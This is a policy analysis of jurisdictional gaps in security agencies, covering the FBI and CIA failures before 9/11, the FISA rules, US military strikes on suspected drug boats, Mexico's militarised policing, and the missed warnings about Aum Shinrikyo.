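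The search for Mihdhar went to a single agent who had just finished his first year at the FBI and had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He was the second intelligence agent to join New York's bin Laden squad. Zegart reports that from October 2000 to June 2001 all but one of the squad's agents worked on criminal cases, and that the exception called himself the squad's "leper". The new agent checked local records and the hotel on Mihdhar's entry form, and on 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles. The FBI had plenty of experienced agents, so this capacity gap came from its own priorities. On the night of the attacks, the FBI's information technology centre used Mihdhar's name and public sources to find his correct address in a few hours.

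It is uncertain whether watchlisting or detaining Hazmi and Mihdhar would have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have done so, because al-Qaeda had adapted when some of its men could not enter the country, and neither Hazmi nor Mihdhar was one of the pilots. It thought that detaining them could have derailed the plan, but that investigators starting in late August would have needed luck as well as skill to find them in time. Zegart puts more weight on earlier opportunities. Hazmi met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams between May and July 2001, so agents following him might have found most of the plotters.

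### Zacarias Moussaoui

Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, began training on a Boeing 747 simulator in Eagan, Minnesota, on 13 August 2001. He had no pilot's licence, had paid more than $6,000 in cash and was curious about how the doors worked. An employee of the flight school telephoned the FBI, whose Minneapolis agents soon suspected that he was planning to hijack an aircraft. They had no crime to charge him with, but he had overstayed his visa, and the immigration service arrested him straight away. This first handover worked because an immigration officer with the legal power to act already worked with the agents on the local Joint Terrorism Task Force, an FBI-run unit of staff from several agencies.

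The agents next wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. They feared that they lacked the evidence for a criminal warrant, so they asked headquarters for a FISA warrant, which required a link to a foreign power. French officials connected him to Ibn al-Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's lawyers did not think that was enough and declined to send the application to the FISA court. If the lawyers were right, this was an authority gap. When a headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people "spun up", a Minneapolis supervisor said he was doing so because he wanted to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

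It is still unclear whether the FBI could lawfully have searched the laptop. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that probable cause "was not clear" and that nobody had committed intentional misconduct. It also faulted the FBI for failing to reconsider a criminal warrant and for being too conservative about FISA.

Better information would probably have settled the legal question. Ahmed Ressam, whom a customs inspector had caught in December 1999 with explosives meant for an attack on Los Angeles airport, was cooperating with American investigators. After the attacks he recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps, but nobody had asked him in August. The FBI's London office asked the British about Moussaoui on 21 August, but they did not treat the request as urgent. On 13 September the British received intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp,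 and they passed it on the same day.

On 23 August Tenet received a briefing on the case titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it an FBI matter and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September. This was a duty gap, because the head of one agency assumed that the other was handling the case.

The FAA had the power to order tighter security on airliners. On 4 September FBI headquarters sent the FAA and several other agencies a summary of the Moussaoui case that left out the Minneapolis agent's belief that he meant to hijack a plane. The Minneapolis supervisor thought the summary inadequate and sent the agent to the local FAA office to explain in person. This should have given the FAA the missing information, but it seems to have done nothing. The Minneapolis agents also did not know that in July a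 colleague in Phoenix had warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. Headquarters managers did not see the Phoenix memo until after the attacks.

Moussaoui later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received a life sentence. His belongings contained evidence of contact with Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the planners of the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought this connection might conceivably have led investigators to the core of the plot, but only with fast help from Germany. It also thought publicity about the arrest might have derailed the plot.

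### "No one was firmly in charge"

The 9/11 Commission thought that the lack of information sharing often blamed for these failures was a symptom. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team. It wrote that "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case" of Hazmi and Mihdhar.

The 9/11 Commission asked who should have managed the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers. James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, answered that everyone involved was responsible. The director of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what others did. In a December 1998 memo, CIA Director George Tenet had written, "We are at war", and asked for no effort to be spared. The head of the NSA believed that the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA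 officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

This is close to the volunteer's dilemma, except that Diekmann's players always know that something needs doing, and most of the officers did not. It also supports the Commission's distinction between symptom and cause. If every agency had been able to search every other agency's files in January 2000, Hazmi's surname would have been easier to find. But some officer would still have had to look for it and then decide that a man with a US visa who had vanished in Bangkok was worth a call to the FBI, and a shared database would not have made that anyone's job.

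The same agencies had cooperated well only weeks earlier. In December 1999, after Jordan arrested sixteen al-Qaeda plotters and Ressam's capture made the front pages, the FBI shared information freely and warnings reached local police and airport managers. The Commission credits this cooperation to public knowledge of a real, named terrorist and to existing worries about computer failures at the new year, after which the government relaxed.

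### Law, misreading or organisation

Some officials blamed the law. In September 2002 a government lawyer told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review that restrictions in the FISA court's orders were maintaining an "increasingly destructive barrier". Legal restrictions explain some of the hesitation over Moussaoui, because the FBI had to show a link to a foreign power, but very little of what happened in January and March 2000, since no wiretap rule stopped the CIA from giving two names to the State Department.

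The Commission and the Inspector General mostly blamed misreading of the law. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI "failed to use the FISA statute fully", and its review also describes individual failures, poor analysis and poor circulation of intelligence. FBI agents misread the 1995 procedures, and the procedures themselves followed court decisions that the Court of Review would later call mistaken. Agents can reasonably be blamed for their own misreading but hardly for the one behind the procedures, because a Justice Department lawyer who ignored several appeals courts would have risked losing a spy trial.

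Zegart agrees that officials misread the rules, but argues that so many erred in the same direction because the CIA and the FBI had organised themselves for the Cold War and for solving crimes, and could not change. Agents guarded evidence for trial out of habit, and promotions went to people who stayed inside their own agency. "No one's career is ever ruined by being too restrictive about classified information," one senior intelligence official told her. By her count, studies published between 1991 and 2001 had already made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies, of which 35 were fully carried out and 268 led to no action.

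She counts eleven missed opportunities at the CIA and twelve at the FBI. She rejects the objection that warnings are easy to spot only in hindsight, because the CIA had already identified these men as important, put them under surveillance and reported on them to its director. In her view, the CIA found the signal and then lost it. She also argues that missing all eleven chances points to a more basic problem at the agency than bad luck.

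The numbers support Zegart's argument only up to a point, because the 23 missed opportunities overlap. Three of the CIA's eleven are failures to put the same two men on a watchlist, and seven of the FBI's twelve are occasions when somebody raised the threat and nobody ordered a wider search. If the misses had been independent, and the agencies had an 80% chance of missing each opportunity, the chance of missing all 23 would have been about 0.6%, and bad luck would be a poor explanation. The December 1999 alert also shows that the agencies could work together for a few weeks when everyone was frightened. They lacked a routine for working together at other times, and Zegart and the Commission largely agree on that point.

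### How the rule changed

Congress first changed the law with the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Officials now had to certify that foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of FISA surveillance, rather than "the purpose", and the act expressly allowed intelligence officers to consult law enforcement officers. The FISA court responded by making the 1995 procedures binding in all its cases. When the attorney general issued looser procedures in March 2002, the court accepted them only with changes. Prosecutors could not recommend starting or extending FISA surveillance, and the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review had to be invited to their meetings with the FBI. The government called this second rule the chaperone requirement. It appealed the court's decision, the first such appeal since FISA became law in 1978.

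In *In re Sealed Case*, decided on 18 November 2002, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held that FISA, as originally enacted, had never barred the government from using FISA material to prosecute spies and terrorists. It reasoned that FISA defines an American "agent of a foreign power" largely by crimes such as terrorism and sabotage, and that arresting a terrorist is one way to protect the country. The judges added that the PATRIOT Act had in any case relaxed the test for a FISA order, and that the FISA court had no authority to organise the Justice Department's internal work. They also found no violation of the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The government may now seek a FISA order mainly to prosecute a spy or terrorist, as long as it also has a real foreign-intelligence purpose.

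Civil liberties groups had argued against this reading, and Senator Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the PATRIOT Act, warned that it would let investigators use FISA when their main aim was a criminal case. Congress had passed FISA after the abuses that the Church Committee exposed, and the ruling lowered one of the barriers between secret surveillance and criminal trials. That barrier had also done damage, but less than its reputation suggests, since the *Cole* agent who wanted to join the search in August 2001 already had the right to do so. Neither the Act nor the ruling made anyone responsible for following a suspect from Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles. Congress left that problem to later reforms such as the National Counterterrorism Center.

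## Drug cartels between law enforcement and the military

Before September 2001 the FBI treated a terrorist network mainly as a set of criminal cases. With drug cartels, by contrast, the US government has shifted from law enforcement toward military force. Since September 2025 its armed forces have been killing suspected smugglers of the kind the Coast Guard used to arrest.

A cartel is a business that buys or makes drugs, moves them across borders, and bribes or kills people who get in the way. The U.S. Code similarly describes transnational organised crime as associations that seek power, influence or money and protect themselves through corruption or violence. These activities are all matters for detectives and prosecutors.

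But some cartels also control territory and have armed units too strong for a police patrol. Deserters from the Mexican army's special forces formed the core of the Zetas. In 2015, gunmen from the Jalisco New Generation Cartel shot down an army helicopter with a rocket-propelled grenade. In October 2019, soldiers in the city of Culiacán captured Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the jailed trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Cartel gunmen with heavy machine guns then took over the streets until the government let him go.

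Drug cartels do not fit clearly within one agency's jurisdiction by the usual criteria. They seek private profit, but their routes cross several borders and American overdose deaths run to tens of thousands a year. Stopping a cartel may take financial investigation or military force.

### US powers, from arrest to missile strike

The oldest American approach treats cartel members as criminal suspects. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the federal drug laws, and the FBI has shared that job since 1982. Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, investigates smuggling, and a 2009 agreement with the DEA lets its agents pursue drug cases linked to the border. The three agencies' jurisdictions overlap, and any of them can take a case from the first informant to an indictment. Under the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act of 1986, prosecutors can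 also try the crew of a boat that flies no flag if the Coast Guard stops it anywhere on the high seas.

These agencies cannot search an ocean for speedboats, and the Defense Department filled that gap. It had supported drug policing since 1981, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, but took no direct role in stopping shipments until Congress gave it one in the defence act for fiscal 1989. Section 124 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Detection and monitoring of aerial and maritime transit of illegal drugs*, makes the department the single lead agency for spotting and tracking drug shipments on their way to the United States, which it must do in support of law enforcement. Military crews may intercept a vessel outside US land territory to identify it, communicate with it and direct it to a place that civilian officials have chosen.

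Section 284 lets the defense secretary give police agencies other help, such as transport, training, reconnaissance and intelligence analysts. The agency responsible for the case has to ask for it, and the ban on soldiers making searches and arrests still applies. Under both sections the military finds the boat and the Coast Guard makes the arrest, so law enforcement is still responsible for the problem. The Department of Defense's *FY2027 Drug Interdiction and Counter Drug Activities*, a budget document, still lists both sections as its authorities.

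In February 2025 the State Department designated eight groups as foreign terrorist organisations. Six were Mexican cartels, and the others were Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and MS-13, based in El Salvador. Anyone who knowingly gives such a group money, weapons or other "material support" commits a federal crime, so a gun dealer who never handled drugs can be prosecuted. Banks must freeze the group's funds, and immigration officers can turn its members away. The designations gave prosecutors, the Treasury and border officials new powers, but it is disputed whether they gave the armed forces any. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela and US Military Strikes* (2025) reports that US officials thought a later designation opened "new options" for military action, while critics replied that US law does not explicitly authorise any.

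According to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over government secrecy, President Trump authorised military force against designated foreign criminal groups on 25 July 2025. On 5 August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring anyone to identify the people on board. The first strike came on 2 September. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, issued its memorandum on the legality of the strikes three days later.

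The first boat also shows how much the rules had changed. Forty-one minutes after the first missile, US forces fired again at two survivors clinging to the wreckage, according to *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, an analysis on the national security law site Just Security. A Coast Guard crew would have had to rescue the two men and could then have arrested them.

### The legal argument for the strikes

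The memorandum is still secret, so outsiders know its reasoning mainly from members of Congress who have read it. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman et al., 2026), a brief by lawyers suing to obtain it, collects the members' accounts. The secret memorandum's central claim is that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict", meaning a war between a state and an organised armed group. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said such a conflict requires violence beyond what law enforcement can handle, and opponents with a military-like hierarchy, plans and objectives.

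If such a conflict exists, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. The administration also says it is acting in national self-defence. The memorandum reportedly cites fentanyl's potential as a chemical weapon, according to Executive Functions' *Boat Strikes + Drug-related Military Ops*, a running log by a legal newsletter. In another opinion, Justice Department lawyers wrote that civilians become lawful targets by "assisting in war-sustaining activities", which seems to cover a cocaine shipment that raises money for the enemy.

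The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the closest precedent is the conflict with al-Qaeda, which successive presidents have also fought under the laws of war. Al-Qaeda too was a network without its own territory or a regular army. The comparison is weaker because al-Qaeda had attacked the United States, and Congress then voted to authorise force against those responsible. Congress has not voted to authorise force against cartels.

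A cartel's interest in money does not by itself defeat the government's argument. International courts generally consider how intense the fighting is and how well organised the group is, and pay little attention to motive. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute that classifies armed conflicts, has counted the fighting between Mexico and the Jalisco cartel as an armed conflict. But that cartel was shooting at Mexican soldiers. Most of the legal objections start from the fact that the crews of the boats were not fighting the United States.

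Stein and colleagues argue that drug trafficking is a crime and does not amount to the "protracted armed violence" that the law of war requires for an armed conflict. *Attacking Drug Boats* (Corn and Watkin, 2025) rejects both the self-defence and armed-conflict claims and describes legal condemnation of the strikes as near-unanimous. An overdose is a terrible harm, but it follows a sale, and treating that sale as an armed attack would classify a great many criminals as enemy forces.

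Even in a real war, the Pentagon's law of war manual forbids attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* argues that helping to sustain a war economy does not meet that test. This matters most for boat crews, since it is hard to call a fisherman paid to steer a boat for one night a fighter, even if the men who hired him are.

A separate objection concerns Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and, as CBS News explains, must stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The administration argues that the strikes are not "hostilities" because the crews are too far away to endanger the Americans who launch the missiles. Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'* finds this hard to reconcile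 with the claim of an armed conflict, since the crews would have to be dangerous enough to be at war with the United States but too harmless for the law on war powers to apply.

Whatever its merits, the memorandum removed the usual penalty for officers who overstep a mandate. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains that officials who rely on such an opinion are in practice safe from prosecution. Relying on it therefore made it legally safe to carry out the boat strikes, at least under this Justice Department.

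### What each label permits

The same administration described its operation on land very differently. On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, whom officials took to New York to face drug and weapons charges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026). The Justice Department's lawyers relied on the president's power over law enforcement. Lawfare quotes their view that the operation did "not rise to the level of war in a constitutional sense". According to Newsday, they wrote that troops were there to provide security for the officers making the arrest.

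Maduro, whom prosecutors accuse of large-scale drug trafficking, had a lawyer and a judge, while the men on the boats had neither because the government chose to use a different mandate against them.

| Label | Who acts | What they may do | What they need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal suspect | DEA, FBI, Homeland Security Investigations, Coast Guard | Investigate, board, seize, arrest | Legal grounds, then proof for a jury |
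| Drug shipment in transit | Armed forces | Find it, follow it, direct the vessel elsewhere | A civilian agency to make the arrest |
| Foreign terrorist organisation | Prosecutors, Treasury, immigration officers | Charge supporters, freeze funds, refuse entry | A designation by the secretary of state |
| Enemy in an armed conflict (disputed) | Armed forces | Kill without attempting an arrest | Intelligence that satisfies a commander |
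| Fugitive abroad | Law enforcement officers with military protection | Seize the person and bring them to court | An indictment and the president's order |

The standard of proof drops sharply when a government treats a boat's crew as enemies instead of suspects. Senator Rand Paul, citing Coast Guard figures, has said that about a quarter of the vessels the service boards carry no drugs. If the military chose its targets no better, around 20 of the 81 vessels it had destroyed by December 2026 were carrying no drugs. Its intelligence may be better, but a missile destroys most of the evidence that would show whether a vessel was carrying drugs.

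### The strikes in late 2026

The strikes had killed at least 249 people by 1 December 2026, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). Just Security's *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions* had counted 215 dead by 21 June, so the toll rose by about 22 a month until then and by about six a month afterwards. A strike in the Caribbean on 30 November killed six people and was the first the military had disclosed in more than a month, according to *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (Inquisitr, 2026), a digest of agency reports. Inquisitr puts the number of designated groups at 22.

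Arrests at sea continue alongside military strikes. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress named after the military campaign, covers strikes and interdictions under one heading. The same kind of boat can now be intercepted and its crew tried, or destroyed in a strike. In a statement included in Just Security's timeline, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the administration would not explain why it had not used a standard interdiction instead of a strike.

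Outside checks on the strikes have been slow. In September 2026 Judge Engelmayer found that the government was using the secret memorandum as its "working law", which removed two of the grounds for withholding it, though a privilege for presidential communications may still protect it. He ordered the government to list everyone who had seen the memorandum, and on 27 October he refused to withdraw the order. The Pentagon's inspector general reportedly paused a review of the strikes in March before announcing in May an investigation into whether the military had followed its targeting rules. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes. *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (Bert, 2026), by a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues that a united Congress could still end them through the annual defence authorisation act.

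### Mexico hands policing to its army

Mexico made a similar transfer nearly twenty years earlier, on land and among its own citizens. Its 1917 constitution limited soldiers in peacetime to duties directly connected with military discipline, a stricter rule than the American Posse Comitatus Act. Mexico's Supreme Court loosened the rule in 1996 by allowing the armed forces to help civilian authorities that asked. In December 2006, ten days after taking office, President Felipe Calderón sent about 6,500 soldiers, marines and federal police to the state of Michoacán. Many local police forces in Michoacán and elsewhere were outgunned or paid by the cartels, and Calderón presented the army as a temporary measure while the government built better police forces.

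Mexican lawmakers spent years looking for a legal basis for the military's stopgap role in policing. The Supreme Court struck down one attempt, the Internal Security Law, in 2018. In 2019 Congress amended the constitution to create the National Guard as a civilian force, and the government dissolved the Federal Police. Soldiers and marines supplied much of the Guard's manpower. The same amendment let the armed forces continue policing for five more years, and Congress later extended that period to 2028.

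A 2022 law put Mexico's National Guard under the defence ministry. The Supreme Court overturned the transfer in April 2023 because the constitution defined the Guard as civilian. In September 2024 Congress changed the constitution, moved the Guard to the defence ministry and rewrote the peacetime rule so that soldiers may perform any function the constitution or the laws assign them. This closed the gap in legal authority about as firmly as a country can, but it may not have made Mexicans safer.

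Homicides in Mexico rose from 8,867 in 2007 to 27,213 in 2011, according to the national statistics institute. Those figures alone don't show that the crackdown caused the rise, since presidents send soldiers to places that are already getting worse. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), by the economist Melissa Dell, addresses this problem by comparing towns where the mayoral candidate of Calderón's party, which led the crackdown, barely won with towns where the candidate barely lost. Such towns should be alike in other respects, because chance decides very close elections. Drug-related killings rose substantially after the narrow wins. Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the local traffickers and rivals then fought to take over their territory. Violence also rose along the alternative routes to which the trade moved.

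Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles, Alberto Díaz-Cayeros and Beatriz Magaloni (2015) compared places where cartel leaders were captured or killed with similar places where they were not, before and after. Cartel killings went up, mostly within six months, and murders among the general population stayed higher for longer. Both studies measure the effect of the whole crackdown, which also involved police officers, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from using soldiers. Their results do make it hard to argue that the problem was a lack of force.

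The later handovers did not clearly reduce violence. Mexico recorded more than 30,000 homicides in every year from 2017 to 2024, both before and after the Guard replaced the Federal Police. The government has since reported a marked fall in homicides. In the same period it gave a civilian security ministry new powers to investigate crimes, so the army cannot be solely responsible for the fall.

Few of the killings led to a conviction. *Neither Rights Nor Security*, a 2011 Human Rights Watch report, found that the government blamed about 35,000 deaths on organised crime, but that there were fewer than 1,000 federal investigations and 22 convictions. Murder is normally a state crime in Mexico, so state courts handled some of the other cases. The federal government had taken over the fighting but left most of the cases to the states.

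Soldiers also made cases harder to try. Magaloni and Luis Rodríguez (2020) used a large survey of Mexican prisoners that included the dates and places of their arrests. They found that militarised policing increased torture, while a court reform that gave defendants more protection reduced it. Azam Ahmed and Eric Schmitt of *The New York Times* reported in 2016 that, by the military's own figures, the army killed about eight opponents for each one it wounded. In most wars the wounded far outnumber the dead. The ratio raises the suspicion that soldiers were executing people, and either way the killings left few suspects to put on trial.

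### Gaps that closed and gaps that opened

In both countries the armed forces closed a capacity gap, since a drone can stop any speedboat and an army battalion can outgun most cartel units. Mexico also had an authority gap and amended its constitution to address it. The United States hardly had one at sea, where the Coast Guard could already board boats with no flag and ask other states for permission to board theirs, and prosecutors could try the crews. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) calls the strikes an unlawful expansion of military force into a law enforcement mission.

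The strikes opened a new information gap. Drug investigators work upwards by offering couriers shorter sentences for naming the people who hired them, which is impossible if the couriers are dead. Their phones and cargo are usually lost at sea too. Allies have also become more cautious. Malay Mail (2025) relayed a CNN report that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats because it considered the attacks illegal, and that Colombia's president had ordered his security forces to suspend intelligence sharing until the strikes ended. That intelligence would also have helped the Coast Guard make arrests.

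Another gap is that no agency has to establish who the dead were. At a trial, prosecutors must show that the defendant is the right person and that the packages contained cocaine. Relatives who say the military killed fishermen or farm workers have had to go to court themselves to raise the question.

In October 2025 two men survived a strike on a semi-submersible vessel in the Caribbean. The US government sent one home to Colombia and the other to Ecuador without charging either. Ecuador's prosecutors released the man sent there because they had no evidence that he had committed a crime.

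## Transnational groups split among many agencies: Aum Shinrikyo and Hezbollah

Some groups are hard to see as a whole because their parts lie in different countries and look like unrelated businesses. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had noodle shops in Japan, a sheep farm in Western Australia and a daily radio programme in Moscow, and it was learning to make nerve gas. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran supports, has a political party, an army and, according to US drug investigators, a worldwide money-laundering business. American agencies knew about all three parts of Hezbollah but disagreed on what to do about them.

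### A registered religion and its purchases

Shoko Asahara, a legally blind former yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987. He preached that a war between Japan and the United States would end the world and that only his followers would be saved. In August 1989 Tokyo's metropolitan government registered the cult as a religious corporation, which brought tax breaks and, in practice, freedom from official scrutiny. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff study by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that the cult's assets then grew from about $4 million to about $1 billion in six years. Followers handed over their savings and homes, and the cult ran computer shops and sold bottles of Asahara's bath water for $20. By its own count it had about 50,000 members in 1995, most of them in Russia.

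In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families opposed to the cult, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. The following February Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament and lost badly. After that his preaching turned increasingly to Armageddon, and in 1993 the cult's chemists began making chemical agents.

Kiyohide Hayakawa, the cult's "construction minister", did much of its buying. He visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and helped to buy a Soviet-made helicopter. His notes include the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices, though it is unclear whether he ever negotiated with a seller. In Australia the cult bought a 500,000-acre sheep farm with a uranium deposit and tested sarin, a nerve gas, on the sheep. In the United States two members learned to fly helicopters, and others bought gas masks, molecular design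 software and air filters of the kind used in sealed laboratories.

Several authorities came across parts of this before the Tokyo attack. Most of the examples below come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Police in Kanagawa, next to Tokyo | A lawyer and his family had vanished | No arrests until 1995 |
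| August 1993 | US export officials | A manufacturer distrusted a Japanese customer for a laser measuring device | The sale fell through |
| September 1993 | Australian customs | Hydrochloric acid in luggage, some of it labelled as hand soap | Officers seized the chemicals, and a court fined two members about $1,750 each |
| July 1994 | Police in Yamanashi, west of Tokyo | A foul smell and dying plants near an Aum compound | Members refused the police entry, and they left |
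| July 1994 | Russia's justice ministry | Faults in the cult's registration | The ministry cancelled it, and a Moscow office registered the cult again within weeks |

Each response made some sense for the agency concerned. A customs officer who finds acid in a soap bottle has a dangerous-goods offence to deal with and can close the case with a fine. The Australians went further than most. Their federal police passed on what they knew, and the immigration department refused visas to Asahara and sixteen others in October 1993. But two more members obtained visas that month and lived on the farm until April 1994. The police learned about the chemicals left there only in March 1995, when the new owners called them.

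### Why the Japanese police held back

Japan's Religious Corporations Law was a reaction to the persecution of religions under the imperial government. It barred officials from investigating a registered group's "religious activities or doctrine", and they read that phrase to cover almost everything a group did. The police still had the legal power to investigate Aum's crimes. Hirata (2001), a lawyer who worked with the cult's victims, urged the authorities to stop treating religious status as an excuse and to use the laws they already had. This was mostly a duty gap, because a detective who searched a church and found nothing could expect trouble, while nobody would be held responsible for not searching. Takashi Kakimi, who took over the criminal affairs bureau of the National Police Agency in September 1993, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not see Aum as dangerous at the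 time.

The structure of Japanese policing made things worse. Each of the country's 47 prefectures has its own force. The National Police Agency coordinates them but relies on their detectives to investigate.

On 27 June 1994, members of Aum sprayed sarin from a truck parked beside a dormitory in Matsumoto, a city in Nagano prefecture. Three judges who were due to rule in a land dispute involving the cult lived there. The sarin made all three ill, killed seven other residents (an eighth died later) and injured hundreds. Nagano's police focused their investigation on a local man who kept chemicals at home.

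*Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's 2025 book on the case, describes how three police forces had each found part of the evidence linking Aum to sarin by the autumn. In August, investigators in Nagano found that one of the sick judges had been hearing a case about Aum, and that a company linked to the cult had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. Kanagawa's police, still looking for the Sakamoto family, found that an Aum newsletter had mentioned sarin before the Matsumoto attack. At the end of September they also told the National Police Agency about the dead plants in Yamanashi. The agency ordered soil samples, and on 16 November its laboratory found traces of sarin in them.

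That closed the information gap four months before the attack on Tokyo. The police still did not search the compound, because by then they faced other gaps:

- Authority: the agency wanted to send Tokyo's elite investigators, but Tokyo's police had no Aum case of their own and therefore no jurisdiction.
- Capacity: raiding a sarin plant could kill the officers, and the protective suits belonged to the Defense Agency.
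- Evidence: the police planned to base the search on two cases in which the cult had held people captive, and did not think they could yet prove either.

The gap in Tokyo's authority was smaller than it seemed, because the city's police had a very serious case of their own and did not know it. In June 1993, about 100 people in Tokyo complained of fumes from a building with apparent links to the cult. Members later told officials that they had been spreading anthrax from their Tokyo headquarters at the time.

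The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) gives the dates of the delay. On 25 November 1994 Kakimi's bureau drew up a plan to search the cult's buildings with 600 officers. On 15 December senior officials discussed it for an hour and decided that a search was premature. On 24 February 1995 the bureau settled on a search in early March with about 3,000 officers. Four days later members of Aum kidnapped an employee of a notary's office in Tokyo, who died in their captivity. The nerve gas in Yamanashi had not given Tokyo's police jurisdiction, but the kidnapping did because it happened in the capital. On 17 March the two police bodies chose 22 March for the raid, and on 19 March they were still arguing over the arrangements.

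The next morning five members of the cult punctured bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died and more than 6,000 were injured. Japanese investigators came to believe that the cult had learned of the raid and wanted to disrupt it. Kakimi counts six followers in Tokyo's police who could have tipped it off, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations saw documents suggesting that soldiers had warned it.

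Police raided the compound two days after the attack, as planned, and had arrested 398 followers by early September. The law had not changed between the attack and the raid. An earlier raid might have killed officers in a sarin plant or led the cult to strike sooner. Still, even slight police attention seems to have hampered Aum. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the cult apparently dismantled the truck it had used at Matsumoto after police came to its gate in July 1994, which may be why it used plastic bags and sharpened umbrellas in the subway. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) covers a study by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig that reached a similar conclusion about the effect of occasional police action.

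Japan closed part of the gap in 1996, when parliament let prefectural police forces pursue organised crime beyond their own borders. The government had withdrawn the cult's religious status in October 1995, but in 1997 a panel decided against outlawing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 1999 law allows continued surveillance of the group, and the Ministry of Justice counted about 1,600 members of successor groups in January 2025.

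### Why American agencies had not noticed

The Senate subcommittee's staff found that no American law enforcement or intelligence agency had considered Aum dangerous before the subway attack, even though the cult had kept an office in New York since 1987. A counterterrorism officer told the staff that the group was "not on anybody's radar screen".

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suggested several reasons why U.S. agencies missed Aum. Intelligence agencies apparently concentrated on governments that might build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Aum was not a government. Export rules similarly restricted sales of some equipment to countries such as Iran and Libya, so a private buyer from Japan met fewer obstacles. Customs officers, the FBI and intelligence analysts could each hold a useful fact without knowing that another agency needed it. The staff proposed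 that later hearings consider whether the country should have a national clearinghouse for information about terrorism and a single coordinator above the agencies. They did not try to show that either would have caught Aum.

Noticing the cult before the subway attack probably would have been difficult for U.S. agencies. Most of what it did in the United States before 1995 was legal, and it attempted several of its most alarming purchases in the three months before the attack. Flying lessons and air filters meant little without the news from Matsumoto, but that news was public. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Japanese newspapers reported the sarin near the compound and linked Aum to Matsumoto before the subway attack. In January 1995 Kyle Olson, an expert outside government, described Matsumoto as a terrorist rehearsal and predicted that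 the next target would be the Tokyo subway, although he did not name the culprits. An analyst assigned to compare such reports with customs and export records would have had a fair chance of noticing the cult.

The CIA and the FBI had a different problem before September 2001, because one of them already knew that its suspects mattered. No American agency had a reason to pass on information about Aum. The cult's danger to US security, which the Senate staff called clear, is also less certain than its danger to Japan. CIA's *Possible Threats by Aum Shinrikyo to US Interests* (1995), a memo written four days before the staff published their study, treated the reported plots against American targets as press speculation.

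### Hezbollah and Project Cassandra

The DEA launched Project Cassandra in 2008 after gathering evidence that Hezbollah had become a crime syndicate, which some investigators thought was collecting $1 billion a year from drugs, weapons and money laundering. In one laundering method, traders bought used cars in the United States and shipped them to West Africa, where the proceeds could be mixed with cocaine money on its way to Lebanon. According to Meyer, in *Did the U.S. Let Hizbullah Off the Hook as Part of the Iran Deal?*, thirty American and foreign security agencies helped the DEA map the network.

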